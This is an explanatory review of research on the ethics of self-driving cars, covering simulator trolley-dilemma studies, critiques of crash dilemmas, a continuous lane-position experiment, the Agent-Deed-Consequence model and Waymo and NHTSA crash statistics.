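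One explanation comes from the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who distinguishes the value people attach to an action from the value they attach to its outcome. Pushing someone feels wrong in itself, so people who read the dilemma refuse. In virtual reality, participants can see the five people on the track, and concern for the outcome may outweigh that feeling. Steering a car doesn't feel wrong in itself, which would explain why responses to driving dilemmas change little. But when researchers made the deaths in a virtual footbridge dilemma more vivid, participants were no more likely to push, so the explanation remains uncertain.

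Findings on self-sacrifice also conflict. Most participants in the Osnabrück experiment sacrificed themselves, and so did most of the 60 people in another virtual driving study. None of the 15 people in a third study did. Differences in the scenes, the number of victims and the participants could all have contributed.

People may behave differently in virtual reality than they would if they thought the danger was real. The virtual reality studies in which about 90 percent of participants save the larger group are much more like surveys than like Michael Stevens's staged railway experiment, where most of the seven participants did not pull the lever.

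Even an action in a simulator doesn't always reveal a preference. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which 32 drivers had two seconds to act in poor visibility. When the choice was between hitting five pedestrians and hitting one, only 43 percent spared the five. When the alternative was to hit nobody, still only 62.5 percent avoided the five. The others presumably didn't want to hit five people, but failed to see the way out or to steer in time. The same failures must have affected the first version, so its result doesn't show that most drivers rejected saving the greater number.

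### What the simulator leaves out

People in a simulator know they are not at risk. Bergmann and colleagues acknowledge that their self-sacrifice trials may lack a real survival response. They add that this could be an advantage for studying moral choices instead of instincts. But the lack of a survival response makes the trials a poor guide to how many drivers would really steer off a cliff.

The trials can also feel like a game. Critics cited by Pucci and Gagliardi note that participants in the 2017 experiment steered with a keyboard, heard a tone counting down the time and had no story to explain why they were in the car. Bergmann and colleagues note that their repeated trials with different numbers of people may have led participants to think they were supposed to count. However, Sütfeld and colleagues found that experience with video games had almost no influence on people's choices.

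Researchers can't simply keep adding realism. Some of the same critics argue that if an experience would be wrong to impose in reality, it is also wrong to impose in a simulation that feels real. A trial that convinced people they were about to kill a child would provide excellent evidence, but no ethics committee should approve it. Even in the milder Osnabrück experiment, 15 of the 216 participants stopped early because they felt sick or objected to the task, and those who objected may have had different moral views from those who stayed.

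The samples are smaller than those in online surveys, and many of the participants are students. The 2019 studies analysed 178 people, with average ages of 23 and 21. An online survey can balance its sample by age and gender much more cheaply, though it has its own biases.

Most trials also offer only two choices. *TrolleyMod v1.0* (Behzadan, Minton and Munir, 2018) describes free software for building such experiments in a detailed driving simulator. The car accelerates by itself, the driver can only swerve left or right, and the experimenter can add invisible barriers to make a collision certain. The street looks more realistic than the Moral Machine's drawings, but the driver still has only two options. A few researchers, including Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues in *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026), now use immersive scenes to study ordinary traffic instead.

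### Hurried drivers and unhurried programmers

Sütfeld and colleagues used their 2017 experiment to argue that rules for self-driving cars should draw on human decisions made in the same context, and that value-of-life models were a workable way to do this. Keeling (2017), in a commentary also titled *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, objected that snap decisions are the wrong model. We excuse a driver who chooses badly in a second because nobody can think clearly in that time. But the people who program a car have time to consult others, compare cases and revise their decision, so we can expect them to do better than copy what a frightened driver would do.

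In *Response*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) replied that participants given four seconds to decide had been remarkably consistent, which doesn't suggest that their thinking had broken down. They also denied wanting to copy human behaviour unreflectively. They argued that moral theories disagree and rarely supply numbers, so experiments could provide starting values. Programmers could then remove factors that the law forbids, such as age, or override the values with higher-level rules.

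Consistency is weak evidence of good judgement, because people can share a prejudice. The 2019 comparison also did not test careful reflection. Even participants with unlimited time made between 72 and 82 percent of their choices within about four seconds. Results from the questionnaires that let people treat men and women equally suggest that more thought, or at least a better set of options, can lead to a different rule.

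The proposal to use starting values is more defensible, but it gives the simulator a small role. If programmers removed age and gender from the 2017 model, they would be left mainly with a preference for people over animals and objects, and for groups over individuals. They would still need to know how much risk to a passenger is acceptable to protect a pedestrian, and they can't learn that from trials in which every choice is certain to cause a collision.

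## Should research turn from crash dilemmas to everyday driving?

Most of the questionnaire and simulator studies discussed so far present people with a crash that is certain to harm someone. Several philosophers and psychologists think this is the wrong thing to study. They would rather examine how a car should approach a crossing or pass a cyclist. In these situations the car hardly ever hits anyone, but how it drives continually affects who might get hurt. Others reply that dilemmas are still useful, though not in the way most surveys have used them.

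### The case against dilemmas

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, think it would be irresponsible for developers not to prepare cars for crashes, but they see three differences between that task and the trolley problem.

One difference between the trolley problem and a self-driving car is who decides and when. The person at the switch decides alone and on the spot, whereas engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and ordinary citizens all have a stake in a car's rules and need to agree on them in advance. This objection counts more against simulator studies than against questionnaires, since people answering a questionnaire without a time limit are also thinking about an emergency in advance.

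Another difference is responsibility. The philosopher Allen Wood complained that trolley stories leave out who is responsible for the danger. In real life, a company or public agency is responsible for the trolley, and the law forbids bystanders to touch the switch. Nyholm and Smids think Wood goes too far in dismissing the stories altogether, but they agree that nobody can set rules for cars without also settling who is responsible when someone gets hurt.

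The third difference is uncertainty. Nyholm and Smids imagine a self-driving car with five passengers and a heavy truck that suddenly veers towards it. The car can escape only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. The truck's weight and its speed on impact are uncertain. The truck driver may steer back or brake at the last moment, the road may be slippery, and the pedestrian may jump aside. The choice is therefore between sets of probabilities, rather than between five lives and one. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people who would refuse to save the five if it meant certain death for the pedestrian would accept a 1 percent chance of killing him.

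However, their example changes both the certainty of the pedestrian's death and the number of lives saved per death. If the pedestrian is certain to die, the car kills one person for every five it saves, but if the risk is 1 percent, it kills one for every 500. People may accept the second case because it saves more lives per death, not because they think risks are morally different from certainties. To find out, a survey could lower both risks together, setting a 1 percent risk to the pedestrian against a 1 percent risk to all five passengers.

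Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubts that a car could face a proper dilemma. The car would have to be unable to avoid a crash but still have enough control to choose the victim. If its systems have generally failed, it probably can't choose. If the car is working and a pedestrian appears in front of it, the outcome depends on speed. At low speed the car can choose, but swerving into a wall would probably only injure its passenger, while hitting the pedestrian could be fatal. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car may have no time to steer. Himmelreich presents this as a worry rather than a proof, since it depends on engineering facts.

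The worry is most convincing when the choice is between a passenger's life and a pedestrian's, because the car's body and seat belts protect only the passenger. It is less convincing when the car must hit one of two pedestrians, because a car moving slowly enough to steer could still kill either of them.

According to Himmelreich, Goodall's objections to dilemmas include that they are rare and that they offer only two options. Himmelreich does not accept rarity as an objection. Given enough driving, even a rare emergency will happen, and the software will have to do something.

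In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2020), Davnall uses vehicle dynamics to argue that the car should respond to every supposed dilemma by making its best emergency stop. Even if that is right, it doesn't determine how fast the car should drive or how much room it should leave before an emergency.

De Freitas, Anthony and colleagues (2020) go furthest in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*. They consider the dilemmas too contrived to be of practical use and want engineers and policymakers to ignore them. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* proposes testing cars for common sense instead. We presume that people who pass a driving test have the common sense to behave acceptably in situations the test didn't cover, but we shouldn't presume this of a car.

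### What a dilemma can test

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that crash dilemmas would be useful even if no car ever faced one. Keeling compares them to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. The law assumes that gas particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No real gas meets these assumptions, but the law still predicts fairly well how many gases behave. Similarly, an imaginary crash can show whether one feature of an action matters morally, because it holds everything else constant.

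Keeling illustrates this with a motorcyclist who is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a nearby self-driving car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill the motorcyclist but save the crowd. A car programmed only to minimise harm has to accelerate. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, which would mean that it also matters whether the car does the harm or merely allows it.

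Keeling uses this example against De Freitas and colleagues, who wrote in an early version of their paper that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. They could reply that a main goal need not be the only one. But anyone who wants a car to follow only the total-harm rule must either accept that the car should run down the motorcyclist or change the rule.

Keeling's answer to the objection about uncertainty uses the standard model of decisions under risk. The car should choose the action with the highest value of

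Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

Each ωᵢ is a way the world might be, such as one in which the pedestrian steps out. The term cr(ωᵢ) is the car's confidence that the world is that way, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of the outcome the action would then produce. Keeling argues that dilemmas help us specify u. We have to decide what makes an outcome good or bad before we can average over outcomes, and that question is the same whether or not the outcomes are certain.

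However, the two parts are harder to separate when chance matters in itself. Suppose a car must kill one of two people. One program always hits the person on the left, and another picks at random. One person dies either way, so the programs tie if u counts only deaths, but people who favour lotteries think the second is fairer. Keeling's model can allow for this, because it treats the way an outcome came about as part of the outcome. But researchers can't learn how much a fair chance is worth from dilemmas in which every result is certain, so they would need cases that include risk.

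Some philosophers have tried to turn their views on dilemmas into instructions for the car, as Leben did with maximin. Keeling concedes that this fails, because a car can't be sure even how many people a crash will involve, let alone how likely each is to survive, and much driving software learns from examples rather than following written rules. He thinks philosophers should use dilemmas to work out what makes an action right, and leave it to engineers and others to design a car that respects the answer. Utilitarians make a similar distinction when they hold that only happiness matters in the end, but advise people to act out of gratitude or kindness instead of constantly calculating.

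The same distinction helps explain why dilemmas make poor benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI researchers score their systems. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects that a system that scores highly on the Moral Machine's data has only matched the average preferences of the people who used the Moral Machine, so the benchmark treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts. LaCroix thinks dilemmas have proper uses in designing machines, but not as benchmarks.

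Keeling's defence depends on trusting our reactions to imaginary cases. *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* questions that trust. According to the article, people's opposite reactions to diverting the trolley and pushing the man off the footbridge probably don't track a real moral difference. If that is right, the motorcyclist example shows how people feel about doing harm and allowing it, but not that a car should treat the two differently. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, still describes the value of the trolley comparison as controversial.

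Keeling and the critics agree that nobody should turn answers to dilemmas directly into driving instructions. A dilemma can expose a bad principle, but developers can't use one to work out how much room a car should leave a cyclist.

### The statistical trolley

Another defense of dilemmas is that they occur in ordinary traffic. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan introduced the idea of a "statistical trolley" in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. A small change in how a car drives makes almost no difference on any one trip, but over millions of trips it affects how many people die and who they are. The bull bar in their title is a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects the vehicle but can make a collision worse for a pedestrian. Someone who fits one isn't choosing between two particular people, but if enough drivers do it, some pedestrians will die who would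 otherwise have lived.

Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars passes between a cyclist and a van a billion times a year. If the cars keep to the middle of the gap, six cyclists and two people in vans die each year. If they drive slightly closer to the van, three cyclists and four people in vans die. The second setting saves one life overall, but two more people in vans die. Whoever picks the setting faces a choice like the one at the switch in the trolley problem, except that nobody knows in advance who will die.

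Developers have considered such choices. Krügel and Matthias Uhl cite a 2014 Google patent on where a car should drive within its lane. The car might move away from a large truck on one side even though this brings it closer to a small car on the other.

The statistical trolley answers the complaint that dilemmas never happen, but surveys about certain death are still not a good guide to traffic. In a dilemma, the crash is given and the only question is who should suffer. In traffic, a developer can accept more crashes to make the average crash less deadly, and a dilemma can't capture whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Also, the person on the trolley's side track gains nothing, while a cyclist who faces a tiny risk on each trip benefits from using the road and may ride in a self-driving car the next day. That might make a small imposed risk acceptable even to someone who would never divert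 the trolley.

Himmelreich argues for studying ordinary situations directly because cars meet them constantly and because they require specific answers. A principle such as "protect pedestrians" doesn't determine how fast a car should approach a crossing when a parked van blocks the view, or how long it should hold up the traffic behind it. Safety competes with mobility in these situations, and legal incentives also affect manufacturers' choices. In the World Economic Forum's *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018), Himmelreich cites Barbara Fried of Stanford, who argues that tragic dilemmas lead people to think moral problems arise mainly in extreme circumstances. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* similarly argues that the trolley problem distracts experts from design choices that matter far more.

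### Choosing a place in the lane

Krügel and Uhl turned the statistical trolley into a simple task that took a few minutes. In December 2021 they showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a yellow self-driving car between two other road users. The sample matched the population aged 18 to 69 by age, gender and federal state. Each person slid the car left or right to whichever of 99 positions they thought it should drive in. In a 2022 draft, Krügel and Uhl called this "a continuous trolley problem".

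People were told that a collision was very unlikely but possible, and that the car was more likely to hit whichever road user it was closer to. It could not hit both, but if it hit either, everyone involved would die. Red bars under the two road users showed the probability of hitting each one. The total probability of a collision was lowest when the car was exactly in the middle, and rose faster and faster as the car moved towards either side. People had to answer two questions about these rules correctly to take part.

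Each participant saw one of 29 situations. In 24 of them, the self-driving car drove between two other cars with up to five occupants each. The self-driving car was empty in 15 of these, and in the other nine participants were asked to imagine riding in it. In the remaining five, the self-driving car was empty and drove between a cyclist on its right and a car with one to five occupants on its left. The software chose the yellow car's starting position at random. The researchers also mirrored the situations in which the two other cars had unequal numbers of occupants, so that a general preference for left or right would not distort the results.

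A table with invented numbers shows what was at stake. The participant is riding in the yellow car, between a car carrying five people and a car carrying one. Each figure is per billion drives through such a gap.

| Position | Risk to each of the five | Risk to the one | Risk to the participant | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 10 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| Closer to the car with one occupant | 6 | 17 | 23 | 70 |

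The participant's risk is the sum of the other two, because the participant dies whichever car they hit. Moving away from the fuller car reduces expected deaths from 80 to 70, but it raises the participant's risk by 15 percent and the lone traveller's by 70 percent. An engineer who only wants to avoid collisions would stay in the middle. So would someone who follows maximin, because the middle gives the worst-off person the lowest risk. Someone who wants to minimise total harm would move away from the fuller car.

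On average, people put an empty self-driving car almost exactly in the middle when each of the other cars had one occupant, and closer to the car with fewer people whenever the numbers were unequal. As the fuller car went from one occupant to five, the average position moved by only about nine of the 99 steps. Individual answers varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 19 steps around the trend, so the average may combine many people who stayed near the middle with others who moved a long way.

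People who imagined riding in the car gave much the same answers. Their average position moved by between six and seven steps over the same range, and the difference from the answers for an empty car could easily be due to chance. Krügel and Uhl also checked whether these people were counting themselves among the victims. If they were, a passenger between a car with four people and a car with one should choose the same position as someone placing an empty car between cars with five and two. Again, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

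Passengers' failure to realise that they were adding to their own danger can't explain much of the result. The researchers invited some of the participants back and showed them a car with five occupants on one side and a car with one occupant on the other. They asked 51 people to put their own car where they were least likely to crash, and the average answer was 49.5, the middle. Another 57 chose between two pictures, and 50 picked the right one. When the researchers then asked all 108 in words, 99 answered correctly.

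Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain deaths, which might ease the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues found. The comparison is limited, because that dilemma appeared only when respondents considered buying a car, and Krügel and Uhl asked only where the car should drive. To compare the two, a researcher would have to offer buyers a choice between a car that stays in the middle and one that makes room for vehicles carrying more people. The risk was also hypothetical, so Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with money that participants lose if "their" car crashes.

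The results for cyclists are less clear. When the only people at risk were a cyclist and one person in a car, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, but if people had no real preference, a difference at least this big would still occur by chance about 9 times in 100 (p = 0.088). When the car on the other side had more occupants, participants moved closer to the cyclist, much as they did when a car with one occupant took the cyclist's place. The study deliberately made every collision fatal for everyone involved, so greater vulnerability can't explain any extra room. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists might deserve a little more room because they put other people at less risk, an argument close to Kauppinen's view of responsibility. On a real road, a cyclist is far more likely to die in a collision than someone in a car, so the study can't show how much room people would give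 a cyclist in practice.

To follow the participants' wishes, a system would also need the number of people in each vehicle. Krügel and Uhl imagine that connected cars could share this information. Passengers would then have a reason to want their car to overreport its occupants, since they would get more room for each extra person reported.

### Judging the driver, the rule and the outcome

Krügel and Uhl described only numbers, positions and types of road user. In everyday life people also judge traffic by who is driving, why they are in a hurry and whether they obey the rules. The Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, which Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine introduced in 2014, tries to include all of this. According to the model, people judge a situation by combining three assessments:

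- **Agent:** whether the person has good character and intentions.
- **Deed:** whether the action follows moral or legal rules.
- **Consequence:** whether things turn out well.

The three parts correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. If all three are good, people should find the situation acceptable, and if all three are bad, unacceptable. An ambulance driver who drives carefully and gets a patient to hospital in time is good on every count. The interesting cases are mixed, such as a kind driver who breaks a rule and causes no harm. A programmer could give each part a score and a weight and add them up:

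judgement = w_A · A + w_D · D + w_C · C

In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) were the first to test the model in traffic. They analysed answers from 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, most of them in North America. Each person read two short stories and rated how acceptable the driver's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. In one story, a parent who is either caring or abusive is late taking a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. The parent either stops or speeds up to beat the red light, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash. In the other, a man who is either kind or hostile to a stray dog drives his mother's cat to the vet, and either obeys or ignores a stop sign.

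All three parts affected the ratings, and following the rules mattered most. It raised the average by 2.73 points, compared with about 2.1 for good character and 1.08 for a good outcome. The story about the cat explained hardly any of the variation in ratings, though, so most of the evidence comes from the school run. There, the parts did not simply add up:

| | Speeds up | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive parent | 2.87 | 4.67 |
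| Caring parent | 4.59 | 7.77 |

Stopping raised the caring parent's rating by 3.2 points but the abusive parent's by only 1.8. A simple sum would give both parents the same increase, so a programmer who wanted to reproduce these judgements would need a more complicated formula.

Cecchini and colleagues then tested whether the results held when people watched the events instead of reading about them. Their first study used slightly adapted versions of the two stories with 457 professional ethicists, recruited through a bioethics journal. About half read the stories, and the rest watched computer-generated videos. In the second study, 146 students in a room with a 360-degree screen each rated 15 clips from five stories. In one of the added stories, a driver has to make way for an ambulance on a narrow mountain road. The table shows how many points each good feature added to the average rating,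 compared with its bad counterpart.

| Participants and format | Good character | Following the rules | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 274 philosophers, text (2025) | 2.07 | 2.73 | 1.08 |
| 231 ethicists, text (2026) | 1.06 | −1.37 | 1.97 |
| 226 ethicists, video (2026) | 3.72 | 1.66 | 0.13 |
| 146 students, 360-degree video (2026) | 3.27 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The students' figures are for what they personally found acceptable. When they rated what was acceptable for society, the pattern was similar.

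Character had a clear effect every time, and a very large one in the videos. The effect of rules is much harder to interpret. Ethicists who watched the videos preferred drivers who obeyed the rules, by 1.66 points, while those who read the stories preferred drivers who broke them, by 1.37 points. Combining the two groups would make it seem that rules don't matter at all.

Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have noticed the violation less than viewers did, regarded it as trivial, or imagined circumstances that excused it. But the philosophers in 2025 also read text, and they strongly preferred drivers who obeyed the rules. The effect differed by about four points on a ten-point scale between two similar groups reading nearly the same stories. The switch from text to video can't account for that difference, and Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation. Until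 someone repeats the experiment, developers can't use these studies to determine how much people care about minor traffic violations.

The effect of character is more consistent, but its size depends on the stories. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that their videos opened with striking scenes of cruelty, one showing an abusive parent and the other a man being violent to a dog. Speeding up at a yellow light is a very small offence compared with child abuse. If the parent were only mildly impatient and the driver were doing twice the speed limit, the order might well reverse. Participants also rated what the person "did in the situation", taking the whole story into account, so some may have been condemning the abuse and not the driving.

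In both papers, the researchers asked participants which moral considerations mattered most to them and found no evidence that these priorities changed how much weight they gave to character, rules or outcomes. The researchers find this hopeful because people with different moral theories might still agree on how a car should behave in ordinary traffic. But few people approve of abusive parents, whatever their theory, so agreement would mean more in a case where the theories disagree, such as whether a car should edge into a crossing full of pedestrians when it would otherwise wait for ten minutes.

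Readers of the stories also learn whether the driver crashed. Pflanzer and colleagues point out that this invites moral luck, the tendency to judge people by results they could not control. Two drivers may take the same chance at a yellow light, and people will blame the one who happens to hit something. A car's software has to select an action before the outcome is known, so it can use only the expected consequences. A programmer therefore can't use the effects in the last column of the table to decide how much weight to give to risk.

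### What character could mean for a car

All the drivers in these studies were human. A self-driving car has no feelings about children or dogs, so developers can't simply apply the largest effect in the table to it. Cecchini and colleagues suggest using driving style as a substitute. People may see a car as aggressive if it accelerates hard and pushes into gaps, or as considerate if it brakes gently and lets others go first.

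Judging the deed or the risk already covers much of this. A car that leaves a cyclist more room is safer for the cyclist, whether or not anyone calls it kind. Character adds something only when two cars obey the same rules and create the same risk but treat people differently. For example, one car might slow down early before a crossing, so that a pedestrian can see it will stop, while another brakes late and hard but stops at the same line just as reliably. The second car frightens the pedestrian without being more likely to hit them. That is a reason to prefer the first car, but a planner that counts only collisions would rate the two equally.

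People also care about character because it helps them predict what someone will do next. This applies to cars too, perhaps more strongly. A driver's rudeness helps us predict only that person's behavior, but if a self-driving car cuts in aggressively, every car with the same software will probably do so in the same situation. Judging cars by their apparent character is also risky, because a company could make a car seem considerate without making it safer. A car that waves pedestrians across with a friendly light may earn their trust even if its sensors often miss people in the dark.

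Another possible meaning is the purpose of a trip. Pflanzer and colleagues contrast a car rushing an injured person to hospital with one fleeing the police after a robbery. A driverless taxi could drive a little faster when passengers declare an emergency. But it could not easily check whether they were telling the truth, and the people it passed would bear the extra risk without knowing why.

Nobody in these studies judged a car without a driver, so we don't yet know whether people see any character in one. Researchers could test this on the same 360-degree screen by showing clips of an empty car that follows the same rules and has the same outcome each time, changing only how it brakes, merges and gives way.

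## What can data from real roads tell us?

Data from real roads could show what drivers and driverless cars do when someone is in danger, without relying on imagined crashes. Researchers can use such data to count injuries, but they can rarely use it to identify moral choices, because few records include what else the car could have done.

### How often a car might have to choose

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, the rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one death every 91 million miles.

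Only some fatal crashes give a driver any choice about whom to hit. In others, the driver never sees the danger, loses control or has no time to do more than brake. Nobody seems to have published a count of real crashes that offered such a choice, so the share has to be an assumption. If it is one in 100, and each death is a separate crash, we would expect one choice in every

100 × (100 million ÷ 1.10) ≈ 9.1 billion miles

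The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumed share.

| Fatal crashes that offer a choice | Miles per choice | Choices a year in all US traffic | Choices expected in 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.91 billion | about 3,700 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.1 billion | about 370 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 billion | about 37 | 0.003 |

The last column uses the distance that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier, the total was just over 220 million miles (Quartz, 2026), so the fleet was driving roughly 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would take about 45 years to drive 9.1 billion miles, though the fleet is growing.

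The death rate adds little uncertainty to the estimate. It was 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). The National Safety Council, a safety nonprofit, puts it at 1.12 for the first six months in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. With these rates, the estimate would be between 8.9 and 10.1 billion miles.

Simulations provide some evidence about the share of crashes that involve a dilemma. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the one who had to respond. A driver who can avoid a crash without endangering anyone else faces no dilemma, so most dilemmas for a responding driver would be among the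 remaining 18 percent. The true share is probably much lower, because in many of those crashes the responding car may have been unable to change the outcome.

Choices between injuries would come up more often than choices between deaths. Waymo's figures imply that its cars were in about 182 injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles. If one in 100 of those crashes involved a choice between injuries, there have been about two so far.

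### What crash records leave out

The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) mentions two questions that philosophers can ignore in the trolley problem: whether the trolley could have stopped in time, and whether the driver could have avoided the collision some other way. Researchers looking for dilemmas in real crashes would have to answer both, but police records seldom contain enough detail. They can use national statistics to tell whether a seat-belt law saves lives, but not where else a particular driver could have steered.

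Police records also miss some drivers who made important decisions. Waymo explains that a vehicle that touches nothing in a crash is not recorded as one of the vehicles involved. If a driver swerves away from a child and the car behind then swerves into a cyclist, only the second car will be in the database, even though the first driver may have made the important decision. Police never hear of about 32 percent of injury crashes, according to an NHTSA estimate that Waymo uses.

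One real case resembles the trolley problem. In 2014 a truck lost its brakes on a hill in Ithaca, New York, and the driver had to choose between running over construction workers and crashing into a café, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. The driver chose the café, and a bartender died. Someone who saw only a record of the vehicle, the building and the death would not know the driver had a choice, because the truck never hit the workers. To judge whether the driver chose well, we would also need to know how likely each option was to kill someone.

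*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares simulated crashes with real ones and finds that drivers in real crashes usually slow down, braking harder as the collision gets closer. These drivers may not be choosing at all. A driver who brakes in a straight line may have considered swerving and rejected it, or may not have had time to think of it.

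In-depth crash studies come closer to what is needed. In the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), investigators reconstruct crashes and interview the people involved about how they moved in the five seconds before the first impact. The data are freely available only to participating institutions. The VVM Project, part of a German automotive initiative on automated driving, checked 12,997 urban car crashes in this database for 166 factors linked to danger. From these it calculated the risk of human driving by multiplying how often a situation occurs, how well drivers can control it and how severe the harm is. The results can show which situations a self-driving car must handle well, but not how many of the drivers had to choose between victims.

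Researchers could use the same kind of data to count dilemmas. They would take the positions and speeds at the moment when the driver could first react, then simulate every movement the car could physically make. A crash would count as a dilemma if every movement endangered someone and different movements endangered different people. If one in 100 of the 12,997 crashes were dilemmas, there would be about 130 to study. If none were, the true share for such crashes would very likely be below one in 4,000. The count would depend on how much risk counts as danger, since far more crashes involve a choice between two small risks than between two likely deaths.

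### Ordinary drivers on camera

In naturalistic driving studies, researchers install cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and record their normal driving. Crashes are rare in these recordings, so researchers also study near-crashes, in which someone has to brake or steer suddenly. The recordings include the seconds before an emergency and the many occasions when nobody gets hurt, so they are more useful than police data for studying how drivers divide risk in everyday traffic, such as how much room they leave when passing a cyclist.

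Even the distance drivers leave when overtaking a cyclist is hard to measure well. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) describes a bicycle-mounted camera system that detects passing vehicles and estimates this distance. The estimates are preliminary and still need to be checked against independent measurements, especially for passes wider than 2.4 metres. The system also needs testing with more riders and in more cities. It does not record where in the lane the cyclist is riding, which affects how drivers pass.

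A driver who leaves a cyclist only 1.2 metres when the next lane is empty is being careless, but one who does so to keep clear of an oncoming lorry is balancing the risk to the cyclist against the risk of hitting the lorry. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they measure only the passing distance.

A driverless car's sensors cover both sides of the car on every pass, so operators could study passing distances much more thoroughly than outside researchers can. Waymo's public safety page compares crashes but gives no passing distances.

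### What operators have to report

Under an NHTSA rule called the Standing General Order, operators of driverless cars must report their crashes, including minor ones that a human driver might never report to the police. California collects its own reports. Alam, Zhang and colleagues used a ChatGPT model to extract data from 970 of the California reports, which cover October 2014 to March 2026 and combine form fields, marked diagrams and written accounts. Rear-end crashes were the largest group, with 266 reports (27.4 percent).

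*Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) used rules to automatically sort 322 California reports into 24 standard scenarios, with 98.1 percent accuracy. Rear-end crashes were again frequent, while crashes at intersections were more severe. The scenarios describe how the vehicles were moving, which is useful for designing tests, but a car that stops suddenly for a child can fall into the same category as one that stops for a plastic bag.

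The federal reports also record only how severe the worst injury in each crash was, not how many people had each kind of injury. Researchers could therefore use them to study how badly the worst-affected person was hurt, as maximin requires, but not to add up the total harm.

Automated cars are often hit from behind, so their caution may endanger the drivers behind them. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, reports that 73 percent of automated cars' crashes in autonomous mode involved another vehicle hitting them from behind. That percentage alone does not show that caution causes crashes, because a car that causes very few crashes will mostly be in crashes that other people cause. Goodall therefore used naturalistic driving data to compare how often automated cars and human drivers are hit from behind. Waymo's more recent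 figures allow a similar but rougher comparison.

### Who gets hurt in Waymo's crashes

Waymo compares its record with the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives Waymo's figures through June 2026 for crashes in which anyone was hurt. They cover every such crash in which another party touched a moving or waiting Waymo, regardless of fault. The totals in the last row are calculated from Waymo's overall rates.

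| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All types | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% |

An earlier peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found much the same. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were down 92 percent, and those involving cyclists and those involving motorcyclists were each down 82 percent, according to Waymo's summary of the paper.

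People outside the car have benefited as well as passengers. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were involved in 13 percent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 20 percent of those expected of human drivers. There were too few crashes to tell which of these groups benefited most. Waymo had only seven pedestrian crashes, so the true reduction in these could be anywhere from about 84 to 97 percent. For cyclist crashes, the range is about 74 to 94 percent.

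The figure for rear-end crashes combines crashes in which a car hits the one in front with crashes in which it is hit from behind. A typical rear-end crash involves one car that hits and one that is hit, so human drivers would account for about 85 of each. If Waymo's cars never hit anyone from behind, all 88 of their rear-end crashes would be cases of another driver hitting them, which is about the human rate. The 48 percent reduction could therefore mean that Waymo's cars have stopped hitting the car in front but are still hit from behind about as often as human drivers are. Testing this would require counting the two kinds of crash separately.

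Airbag data give another clue about who bears the risk. Crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle were 82 percent less frequent with Waymo than with human drivers, and those in which one opened in the Waymo itself were 95 percent less frequent. Waymo's rates imply that its own airbags opened in about 13 of the 80 crashes in which any airbag opened, whereas a human driver's would have opened in about two-thirds. People in other vehicles also benefited, as crashes in which only their airbags opened were roughly half as frequent. The difference doesn't show that the software favours its passengers, because a car's front airbags usually open when it runs into something, not when another car hits it from behind, as happens in many of Waymo's crashes.

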